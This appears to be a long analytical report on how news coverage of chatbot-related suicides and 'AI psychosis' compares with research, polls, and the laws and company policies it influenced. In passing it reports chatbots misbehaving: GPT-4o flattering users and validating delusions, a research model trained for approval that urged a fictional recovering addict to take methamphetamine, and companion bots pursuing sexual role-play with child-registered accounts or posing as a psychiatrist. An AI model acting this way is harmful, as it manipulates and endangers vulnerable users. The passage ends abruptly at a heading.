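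Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025) opens with parents who told the US Senate about their sons' deaths, including Adam Raine's father, Matthew, who said that testifying "was not in our life plan". It then turns to research on how three language models answer questions about suicide. A reporter who wanted to add perspective might mention that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, which would make one death sound like almost no risk.

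But the user total isn't a base rate for deaths that a chatbot caused. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users had the same risk as everyone else, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect whatsoever. The effect of the chatbot would be a change in that number:

| Effect on users' suicide risk | Deaths a year | Difference |
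|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1% | 71,280 | 720 fewer |
| None | 72,000 | 0 |
| Raises it by 1% | 72,720 | 720 more |

These percentages are invented, and ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. But in all three cases, reporters could find bereaved families, and some of those families would have transcripts in which the chatbot said something terrible. If the chatbot prevented 720 deaths, hardly anyone could name the people it had saved. So neither a single death nor the size of the user base can show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

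A single case can still show what a chatbot told a suicidal teenager and whether its safeguards worked. Similarly, investigators can find a faulty brake after one fatal car crash without knowing whether that model is more dangerous than others. The Raine case is much stronger evidence about how the chatbot behaved than about the risk to an average user.

A better article would say this next to the case, because the experiments suggest that a figure further down won't undo the first impression. Adding a story about someone a chatbot helped could also mislead readers, who might conclude that harm and help are equally common when nobody knows the real proportion.

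### Experiments with stories about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether fear of one AI risk makes people worry less about another. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

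*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this result to argue that different concerns about AI tend to support one another. The experiment shows only that reading a few headlines about one danger didn't make people forget another. It tested warnings of catastrophe, not accounts of chatbot users who became delusional.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also distinguishes between individuals and institutions. A person can worry about chatbots, unemployment and human extinction at once, because worrying about one more thing takes little effort. But a newspaper has one front page and a research funder has a fixed budget, so one risk could crowd out another in institutions even though Hoes and Gilardi found no sign of this in individuals.

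*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper argues that campaigners should talk about nearby harms, including mental health problems, so it bears more directly on chatbot stories than the other experiments do. A report about a teenager and a chatbot involves a risk to a child, and on this evidence it should move people to act more than a warning about the end of humanity would. But the test did not measure whether the messages left people with an accurate idea of the risk.

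Stories can also change which harms people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), participants named possible harms from AI in healthcare, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. Among people who read no story, 79% of the answers fell into three types: worse health, loss of a service and violations of privacy. People who read a story named a wider range, and those who also discussed it named the widest.

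The researchers measured how widely answers were spread across types of harm using Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly distributed. Entropy rose from 2.33 without a story to 2.93 with one and 3.70 with a story and discussion. Measured in bits, these values correspond to answers spread evenly over about five, eight and 13 types of harm. Thinking of more harms is useful to a product designer, but it doesn't mean judging any of them likely. A reader who hears about AI psychosis for the first time, for example, may be able to imagine it without believing it is common.

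These experiments measured worry, motivation and imagination, not whether people changed how they used chatbots. The ones on wording and uncertainty used health headlines, invented words, official statistics and COVID-19 research. Their results probably apply best to chatbot news when the mechanism is general, such as readers confusing "linked" and "might cause". The findings about hedges are less safe to apply, because Americans in 2021 were unusually sensitive to any doubt about a vaccine, and it's unclear whether chatbots provoke similar reactions.

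### What happens outside the experiment

Participants in these experiments usually read one text and answer questions minutes later, but someone who follows the news may see dozens of reports about chatbot harm in a year. An effect of *d* = 0.2 from a single article might grow with each new one, or fade as the reader stops noticing. Repetition could also undo the effect of a caveat. If nine articles say that chatbots cause delusions and a tenth adds that nobody has proved it, an experiment using only the tenth would probably overestimate how much the caveat helps.

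People also choose what they read, whereas an experiment shows the article even to people who would never have clicked on it. Those who open a story about AI psychosis may already be worried or have a relative who is ill. The BBC trial came closer to real life because its participants had chosen to read the article. But they had also chosen to answer the survey, and they already trusted the statisticians, rating their trust at an average of 5.28 out of seven.

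Researchers also often remove inattentive participants. In Wingen and colleagues' first American study, 277 of the 753 people recruited failed a check on how the findings had been published, even after a second chance to read the text. Excluding them made sense because people can't react to a label they haven't read. But many people read the news that carelessly, so even the small effects found for these labels may be overestimates for the public as a whole.

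Little of this research followed people for long. Gibson and Zillmann's one-week delay is short compared with the months or years over which people form opinions about a technology. Psychologists have sometimes observed a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a claim after they have forgotten the reason to doubt it. Readers might likewise forget a caveat about cause and remember the claim it qualified. A news app could test this by randomly assigning subscribers to see hedged or unhedged headlines about chatbots for six months and questioning them six months later, though it couldn't control what they saw on television or heard from friends in the meantime.

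## What the public believes about chatbot risk, compared with the evidence

Polls come closer than experiments to showing what people believe after months of news stories, comedy segments and conversations with friends. But polls don't show what caused those beliefs, and on this subject rewording a question can triple the result.

### Awareness

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how much they had heard about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% had heard a lot, up from 28% in August 2024. The share who had heard nothing fell from 28% to 13%. Parents of teenagers had heard more. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,458 of them in autumn 2025, 55% had heard a lot and 4% had heard nothing.

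These questions are about the products, but pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people have heard of the Raine lawsuit, "AI psychosis" or any of the studies. So it's unclear how many Americans have the reported harms in mind when they answer questions about chatbots.

### Risk to others and to oneself

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to hurt or help people who use them for support with three problems. The margin of error for the full sample is 1.8 percentage points (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

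| Support with | More hurt | More help | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 39% | 19% | 14% | 27% |
| Depression | 36% | 17% | 14% | 33% |
| Stress | 29% | 22% | 18% | 31% |

Older Americans are less likely than young adults to have an opinion on whether chatbots help or hurt lonely people, but the opinions they do have tend to be more negative. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 40% of adults aged 65 and over are unsure, compared with 15% of those under 30. A smaller share of the older group says chatbots do more to hurt lonely people (32%, compared with 49%). But among people who chose either "hurt" or "help", 74% of the older group and 68% of the younger chose "hurt". For depression, the figures are 80% and 64%.

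People worry less about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expect a negative effect on them personally. Among the 2,605 chatbot users in the sample, 15% said using them hurts their relationships with other people, 13% said it helps, and 72% said it does neither. For happiness, 9% said it hurts and 16% said it helps. By contrast, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a May 2026 Elon University poll, found that 69% of adults expect AI to weaken bonds between people.

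Communication researchers call this pattern the third-person effect, in which people tend to think that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. It can be a form of overconfidence, but people can also be right about both themselves and others. If chatbots seriously harmed one user in 100, the other 99 could correctly say that they were fine and that chatbots harm people. The questions also differ, since Elon asked about the future of all AI, while Pew asked users about chatbots now.

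Users admit to some problems. In the Elon poll, 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Neither problem is an illness, but people who report them are aware of at least some of the risks.

### Trust in chatbots for emotional support

YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* draws on two online surveys from spring 2026, each of about 1,100 American adult citizens. When asked to imagine they were seeking therapy, 66% said they would be uncomfortable with an AI therapist in place of an in-person visit, and 23% said they would be comfortable. Fifty-five percent thought AI was worse at therapy than professionals, and 10% thought it was better.

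KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, asked 1,343 adults in February and March whether they trusted AI tools to provide reliable information about mental health. Of those who had used AI for this purpose in the past year, 62% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 16% of everyone else. Users made up 16% of the sample, so about 23% of all adults trusted it. A YouGov poll found that 8% trusted AI for mental health and 40% did not trust it at all.

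*Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) describes a survey in which 76% of parents were "less than comfortable" with mental health chatbots for children. That phrase could include parents with no strong feelings either way.

### How many people use chatbots this way

The published figures for adults range from 6% to more than half. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports the highest figure, which comes from a survey for George Mason University. The university's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* (2025) calls the sample nationally representative, but it had only 507 people.

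The best source on young people is RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the survey, and HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) gives more of the numbers. Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) reports Pew's figure for teenagers.

| Poll | Date and sample | Use | Share |
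|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Spring 2026, about 1,100 adult citizens | Has used AI for therapy | 6% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026, 5,119 adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF | February–March 2026, 1,343 adults | Mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
| Open Minds | December 2025, 507 adults | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 53.6% |
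| Silberling | Autumn 2025, ages 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| HealthDay | November 2025, 1,009 people aged 12–21 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to sleep before an exam is managing stress but probably wouldn't call it therapy. But wording seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 16% and 53.6%, and sampling error in a survey of 507 people is only four or five points. The KFF and Pew figures are safer to rely on because both organisations mostly recruit by randomly sampling addresses or phone numbers.

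Whatever the exact level, use is growing. In RAND's earlier survey of 1,058 young people, described in Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots*, the share was 13.1%. That survey took place in February and March 2025, so the rise to 19.2% took about nine months, although HealthDay dates the survey to "just one year ago". A second poll by KFF (2026), published in June, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that young adults are about twice as likely as adults in general to use chatbots for emotional support.

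### Polls get reworded too

News coverage can change a poll's finding just as it can change a clinical one. Health Tech World's *Four in 10 UK adults open to AI counselling* (2026) accurately describes a survey led by Bournemouth University in which 41% of British participants said they would be happy to use AI for counselling. Johnston's (2026) headline, *AI therapy boom as 41% of Britons turn to ChatGPT for counselling*, presents the same people as already doing so, although the article's first sentence correctly says "would use".

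eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* makes a different change. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that a third of people used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction. Nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily. Chatting to a bot out of boredom counts as social interaction, so "therapy" is the wrong word for the total.

Official reports can also get figures wrong. JCOTS told Virginia's legislators that 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, citing Pew. Pew's figures are 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. JCOTS seems to have added them, which double-counts anyone who uses chatbots for both. The true total is between 10% and 14%.

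Even accurate reports can seem to conflict. In YouGov's *What do Britons think AI chatbots are good at*, only 12% of Britons thought a chatbot would make a good therapist, yet 41% told the Bournemouth team they would use one for counselling. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. But someone on a long waiting list could sensibly give both answers, because they may prefer a poor therapist now to waiting months for a good one.

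### What the research supports so far

The largest collection of reported cases is in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), from King's College London. Clinicians coded 185 accounts that people submitted through a form on the Human Line Project's website. The project is a support group that also supplied many of the Stanford chat logs. Affected people wrote 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners or friends wrote the other 90.

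The clinicians judged that delusions were present in 102 accounts (55%), and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. Social isolation appeared in 57% of the accounts, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%, and four accounts described a suicide. Eight mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, but most gave no outcome.

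Morrin and colleagues state that the accounts don't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. People chose to report, nobody checked their stories, and the pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71% of accounts when deciding whether delusions were present.

The form also affected the numbers. It asked relatives directly whether the person had become isolated, which may partly explain why isolation was 54 percentage points more common in their accounts than in first-hand ones. It did not ask relatives about earlier diagnoses, so the paper's overall figure of 32% with previous mental illness is too low to be useful. Among people writing about themselves, the figure was 55%. A reporter who relied on the overall figure could easily write that two-thirds of the victims had been healthy.

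Dated cases cluster between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention two possible reasons, growing use of chatbots and OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o, which the company admitted was too sycophantic. News coverage may also have contributed. The reporting form opened on 7 August 2025, the month the term "AI psychosis" went viral, so people with recent trouble had just learned a name for it when they became able to report it.

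A second kind of evidence links heavy use with worse mental health. Perlis and colleagues surveyed about 20,800 American adults in spring 2025 and found that daily users of generative AI had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. If a fifth of other people had such symptoms, daily users would be about 1.2 times as likely to have them. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports survey data from Common Sense Media in which the way children use chatbots "is tied to their mental health". Both results are correlations, so it is unclear whether the chatbot use or the mental health problems came first.

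In a trial by OpenAI and MIT, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave 981 adults access to ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence. The widely reported finding that heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, because participants chose how long to chat. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

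The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, or to join a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among Therabot users with depression had fallen by about half on average, much more than among people on the waiting list. This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's benefit, because people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, which doesn't happen when people confide in ChatGPT.

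The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026 lists "unproven effectiveness" among the challenges for mental health chatbots. The Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by then. Two companies advertised that their products had qualified for accelerated review, which a customer could easily mistake for approval.

Surveys of users are also inconclusive. In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, two-thirds of users called chatbots beneficial and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis, but 11% said chatbots had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. If a little over a third of British adults use chatbots this way, that 11% is about 4% of all adults. Government surveys find a psychotic disorder in fewer than 1% of English adults in a given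 year. Passing symptoms are more common than disorders, but some respondents probably had something milder than psychosis in mind. Hospital records such as Vanderbilt's, by contrast, probably miss cases.

There is no sound estimate of how often chatbots cause delusions or suicide. To get one, researchers would need to follow large groups of users and similar non-users, record everyone's mental health from the start, and count new cases in both groups. JCOTS found little evidence of causal links across the whole population, but judged that the known cases justified legislation.

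### Beliefs against the evidence

People may overestimate how common AI psychosis is, but no polls ask them to estimate a number, and there is no reliable figure to compare their answers with. People who say they are "very concerned" don't necessarily think it is common. A parent can be very concerned about a danger that affects one child in 100,000.

People who rely on the news probably overestimate how often the known cases end in death. Suicide deaths appeared in more than half of the fully coded articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed, but in only four of the 185 accounts in the King's sample. That sample may miss some deaths because bereaved families could go to a lawyer instead of a support group, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

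In Pew's poll, a third of Americans said they were not sure whether chatbots do more harm or good to people with depression. The evidence best supports that answer, but choosing it doesn't show that they know the research. Many of them, especially the older ones, may be unsure because they have never used a chatbot.

The other two-thirds were answering a Pew question that doesn't distinguish between very different products. Someone thinking of Therabot has some reason to answer "help", while someone thinking of GPT-4o in early 2025 has some reason to answer "hurt". People who distrust every chatbot probably underestimate the supervised, purpose-built ones. People who use ChatGPT for depression because a therapy chatbot did well in a trial are relying on evidence about a different product.

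The public agrees with specialists about replacing therapists with chatbots. Most Americans think AI is worse at therapy than professionals are, and the experts GAO cites say it is too early to consider replacing professional care with a chatbot.

Parents' estimates of use can be checked more directly, against what teenagers report. In Pew's survey, 53% of parents who had heard of chatbots, or about 51% of all parents, said that their teenager used them, as far as they knew. In a Pew survey of teenagers from the same year, 64% said they used chatbots. So at least one family in eight seems to include a teenager whose chatbot use the parent doesn't know about or wouldn't report.

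Users may also overestimate how much chatbots help them. KFF found that 85% of people who used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 27% were very satisfied. Some may have been satisfied just because the AI agreed with them.

### Does coverage explain the concern?

YouGov seems to have published the only before-and-after comparison. In June 2025, 35% of Americans were very concerned that AI would worsen mental health problems, and by spring 2026, 43% were. Between the two polls, the Raine family sued OpenAI, "AI psychosis" became a popular term, and parents testified in the Senate. If both polls had margins of error of about four points, the margin for the change would be a little under six, so the eight-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

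The timing is consistent with news coverage having raised concern, but many more people had also begun using chatbots, and opinion may have turned against AI in general. YouGov's article doesn't report how concern about other risks, such as job losses, changed over the same months. If that concern also grew by eight points, stories about suicide would be a poor explanation for the increase.

Public concern predates August 2025. In a February 2025 poll of more than 2,000 registered voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigns for regulation, 79% were somewhat or very concerned about AI's impact on younger generations. The Setzer lawsuit had been in the news four months earlier, so this poll doesn't capture opinion from before such coverage either. The question also covered all of AI's effects on young people, not only those of chatbots.

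The views of adults under 30 are the hardest to explain by coverage alone. The share who were very concerned rose from 29% to 45%, but the share who would be comfortable with an AI therapist also rose, from 23% to 37% between August 2025 and spring 2026. These are small subsamples, so the exact changes are uncertain. Frightening stories might explain the added concern, but they would be unlikely to make people more comfortable with an AI therapist. Growing familiarity could explain both changes, since people who use chatbots a lot see more of what chatbots do well and badly.

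The other main explanations have some support:

- **Personal experience.** The gap in trust between KFF's users and non-users is 46 points, far bigger than any gap by age or party in these polls. Experience may build trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to try it. Experience with AI therapy can't explain most of the worry, because only 6% of YouGov's respondents had used it and 7% knew somebody else who had.
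- **General distrust of AI.** Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of people who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, against 60% of those who are more excited. Asian Americans, who tend to be more optimistic about AI, were also the only racial or ethnic group more likely to say that chatbots help lonely people than hurt them.
- **Politics.** Democrats are more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in AI companies (65% against 53%), a gap that barely existed two years earlier. Republicans are slightly more comfortable with an AI therapist, 30% against 23%.

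General distrust seems to me the strongest of the three explanations. Americans who expect AI to be bad for society outnumber those who expect it to be good by 2.5 to one. On loneliness and depression, "hurt" answers outnumber "help" answers by only about two to one. If stories about chatbot deaths had shaped opinion much more than general distrust had, the mental health answers should be more negative than the answers about society. Distrust doesn't explain everything, though, because people are clearly less worried about chatbots for stress than for depression. They seem to consider how ill the user is, which is reasonable, and they could have learned to do so from the news.

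Since 2024, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has risen by 20 points, while the same share among Republicans has fallen by nine. This partisan gap probably has little to do with chatbots, since the presidency changed hands during that time and people tend to trust a government run by their own party.

My best guess is that coverage raised concern by several points, from a level that was already high. A good test would be to ask the same people about their news habits and their worries before and after a burst of stories. Pew could do this fairly easily, because its panel members take surveys repeatedly, but no such study seems to exist yet.

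### Effects on people who use chatbots

Concern about chatbots could make users hide what they do. In the RAND survey, 63% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody. Whether coverage contributed is unknown, because there is no earlier figure for comparison and teenagers hid their feelings from adults long before chatbots existed. However, only 3% of non-users in Pew's February poll called fear of judgment a major reason for not using chatbots.

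Some patients tell their clinicians that they use chatbots. JCOTS cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 35% of psychologists had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional.

Coverage might also lead people to seek help sooner. KFF found that 42% of those who used AI for mental health later followed up with a professional, but it did not determine whether the chatbot, a news story or the illness itself prompted them. The British charity Mind received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but since January concerns about AI have made up nearly 10% of all the concerns reported to it. People may be raising problems earlier, or there may be more problems. Staff who have read about AI psychosis may also be recording chatbot use they would once have ignored.

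None of these surveys documents a case of someone giving up a useful chatbot because of a news story. Overall use is rising, so coverage has not caused most users to quit, but some people could easily have stopped even as the total grew. Those people might have few alternatives. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Among people under 30 who used AI for any kind of health advice, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

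## How coverage influences companies, courts and legislatures

Company executives and lawmakers learn about chatbot harm from the same stories as everyone else, but they can change products and pass laws. They also write committee analyses and official letters, which usually have footnotes, so anyone can check whether a claim came from a study, a newspaper or a lawsuit, and whether its caveats were kept.

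Legislators in 34 American states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Legislators in at least seven states modelled their proposals on SB 243, a 2025 California law, so the evidence that Californians read that year has influenced bills in other states.

### What California's legislators read

SB 243 requires the operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who mention suicide, among other duties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which staff wrote for a hearing in April 2025, copied long passages from NPR, the Washington Post, the Associated Press and the New York Times. It kept most of their caveats about lawsuits. For example, staff wrote that a boy's relationship with a chatbot "is being blamed for his suicide", and they attributed the details to the legal filing.

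The staff were less careful about addiction. Their summary refers to "many studies and reports" on how addictive chatbots are, but their account of the problem relies mainly on an essay in MIT Technology Review and an OpenAI report on GPT-4o. OpenAI had noticed testers using phrases such as "This is our last day together", and the staff included its remark that these instances were apparently benign.

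By July the bill had reached the lower house, where the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) cited more research, some of it second-hand from Scientific American. In its most shocking example, a chatbot told "Pedro", a taxi driver trying to give up methamphetamine, to take a small hit to get through the week. Staff made it fairly clear that Pedro was fictional, but left out that the researchers had trained this model to win approval from simulated users, in order to see whether it would learn to manipulate them. The example shows a danger of that training method, but the model tested was not a product on sale.

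The same document describes a Texas lawsuit in two ways. Staff wrote that a chatbot had "allegedly" encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and had told him it wasn't surprised when children killed their parents. A group supporting the bill wrote that chatbots had led to "a teen trying to kill his parents", a claim that isn't in the staff's account.

Staff of both committees also reproduced the New York Times's description of Sewell Setzer's last messages and of how he died. Under suicide-prevention guidelines, journalists should leave out such details, but the guidelines were not written for committee staff.

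Trade groups objected that the bill would cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which they considered less risky. The Assembly staff responded by citing a New York Times profile of a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. One case is enough to show that people can form such attachments to a general-purpose chatbot, but not that the risk is as high as with a companion app, which is what the trade groups disputed.

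### The attorneys general's letter

Forty-two state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) wrote to a dozen AI companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They made 16 demands, including independent audits, recall procedures and a separation between revenue and safety decisions. They used "delusional" to describe the chatbot's text, not the user's state of mind, and defined delusional outputs as those that are false or likely to mislead, including anthropomorphic ones. This definition is broad enough to cover simple factual errors, such as a wrong date for a battle, and arguably polite phrases such as "I'm happy to help".

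The letter cites news stories for most of the harms it describes. For Setzer's death, the footnote cites a court order from his mother's lawsuit. The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead. At that stage American judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order is not a finding that the chatbot caused his death.

The attorneys general's letter also mentions "incidents of poisoning", but its source, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes only one patient. A 60-year-old man had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors never saw the conversation and wrote that they would never know for certain what ChatGPT had told him, an uncertainty the letter leaves out. When the doctors asked an older version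 of ChatGPT, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning.

The largest distortion concerns children. The attorneys general listed ten kinds of conversation that "parents have publicly reported", such as a chatbot telling a child how to hide that they had stopped taking their medication. Nine of the ten come from a test in which adult researchers for the campaign group ParentsTogether Action talked to Character.AI's chatbots through accounts registered to children. Elsewhere in the letter, the attorneys general accurately called these "child-registered accounts".

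For one of the nine, they cited a news story with a headline about AI companions grooming children every five minutes. The group's researchers had logged 669 harmful replies of all kinds in 50 hours, or one every four and a half minutes. Of these, 296 were grooming or sexual exploitation, about one every ten minutes. No children took part in the test. It still matters to a regulator, because if a chatbot with an adult persona will pursue a sexual role-play with an account registered to a child, the platform's protections have failed even when an adult is using the account.

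The footnotes are unreliable too. The cross-references for the chatbot quotations are off by two, so three of them point to the bromide case, which includes no chatbot transcript.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter to A.I* (2025), describes interactions that "led to" self-harm and violence. The letter it announces uses the weaker word "implicated" in its list of tragedies, but its introduction states that generative AI "has caused" serious harm. The release therefore doesn't exaggerate under the Cardiff rule.

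The best evidence in the letter was OpenAI's own acknowledgement in May 2025 that sycophantic behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health, over-reliance and risky behaviour. OpenAI had little reason to overstate these concerns.

*An Echo Chamber of One*, a paper by clinicians and computer scientists, has since cited the letter as a sign of how concerned society is about AI psychosis. A reader could easily mistake the letter for independent support for the news stories it was based on.

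### Virginia and Illinois

JCOTS did better than the attorneys general or the California committees. Its report to Virginia's legislators has around 130 notes, many of which cite research, and JCOTS repeatedly warns in it about small samples, short studies and correlations. The report also has a box of seven headlines, all about suicide or distress. JCOTS writes in the introduction that some users "experienced serious harms as a result of their interactions with chatbots", which is step 7 on the causal-language scale. In the summary, however, it writes only that chatbot use is "correlated" with harm.

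JCOTS told legislators that the Stanford chat logs came from 19 people who said they had been harmed. But it gave percentages for dangerous replies without saying how few messages they were based on. It also presented such research as support for what journalists had reported, without mentioning that some of the 19 had already been in the news.

JCOTS writes that longer use may make "delusional spirals" more likely and cites the trial by OpenAI and MIT. That trial measured loneliness, social contact, dependence and problematic use, but not delusions.

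Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers. Its purpose clause cites no deaths, studies or news stories, so it doesn't omit any study's caveats, but the text also doesn't show what persuaded the legislators.

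### One death, in order of date

- **28 February 2024:** Sewell Setzer dies at 14.
- **October 2024:** His mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character.AI, and the New York Times reports the case on 23 October. (JCOTS dates the story to April, six months before the lawsuit.) In the same week, Character.AI announces crisis messages and tighter limits for minors.
- **January 2025:** State senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243. StateScoop, a news site about state government, reports that Setzer's death partly inspired it.
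- **April to June 2025:** Garcia campaigns for the bill with Senator Padilla and testifies at several hearings. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025) records a 12–0 vote in the Judiciary Committee on 8 April and a 28–5 vote in the full Senate on 3 June.
- **September 2025:** The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, orders Character.AI and other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots. Garcia testifies in the US Senate.
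- **13 October 2025:** The governor approves the bill, by then the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).
- **29 October 2025:** Character.AI announces that by 25 November it will end open-ended chats for users under 18.
- **January 2026:** The family settles with Character.AI.

The Raine family sued OpenAI in late August 2025, too late to have influenced the California Senate's vote in June. The under-18 ban was much stricter than SB 243 required, so the company that imposed it wasn't simply complying with the law.

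Character.AI cited "recent news reports" and questions from regulators among its reasons for the ban. Companies rarely acknowledge the influence of coverage so directly. But the day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off AI companions altogether, and Character.AI may have been trying to act before a law required it to.

The cause of the first set of changes is harder to identify. Character.AI announced them eight months after the death but within days of both the lawsuit and the newspaper story, so nobody can tell whether the company would have acted on the lawsuit alone.

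### OpenAI in August 2025

On 4 August, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break from ChatGPT and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Three days later it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Many users were upset at losing the old model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. On 26 August, the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and said it would add parental controls, which it introduced a month later.

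The break reminders came three weeks before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit didn't cause them. Stories about delusional users had been appearing since June and may have prompted them. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI cited recent "heartbreaking cases" as a reason to share its plans then. This helps explain the post's date, but OpenAI may already have been working on the measures.

### What coverage can be shown to have caused

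| Change | What came before it | Best evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Four days of use, with many complaints online | OpenAI admitted the fault, but users noticed it first, not reporters |
| ChatGPT's break reminders, August 2025 | Two months of stories about delusions | Timing, and OpenAI's admission |
| ChatGPT's parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine lawsuit and its coverage | Timing, and OpenAI's reference to recent cases |
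| Illinois therapy law, August 2025 | Stories about AI therapists | None in the Act |
| SB 243, October 2025 | The Setzer lawsuit and its coverage | Padilla named the case, and staff quoted the coverage |
| Character.AI's under-18 ban, October 2025 | Coverage, lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill | The company named news reports and regulators |
| Attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | A year of coverage | Its footnotes, though many offices had also received complaints directly |

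News coverage supplied much of the evidence for SB 243 and the letter, but either might have existed without it. Garcia could have told legislators about her son even if no newspaper had covered the lawsuit, though fewer of them might have listened.

Federal policy, as well as coverage, helps explain why so many bills are about children. A White House order of December 2025 discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of this exception.

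Support for such laws grew. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) discusses a follow-up bill on children's safety that passed the California Senate 39–0. SB 243 had passed 28–5. A year of alarming stories may have contributed to the increase, but the two bills were different, and senators had also seen that the first one could become law.

Courts are harder for journalists to influence because a news story is rarely admissible as evidence. Setzer's family settled, so no jury decided whether a chatbot contributed to his death. Some newer cases avoid that question. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that its marketing leads consumers to think ChatGPT has clinical expertise. A transcript could prove Pennsylvania's claim,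 and advertisements could largely prove Florida's, without any research on whether chatbots make people ill.

### News as an early warning

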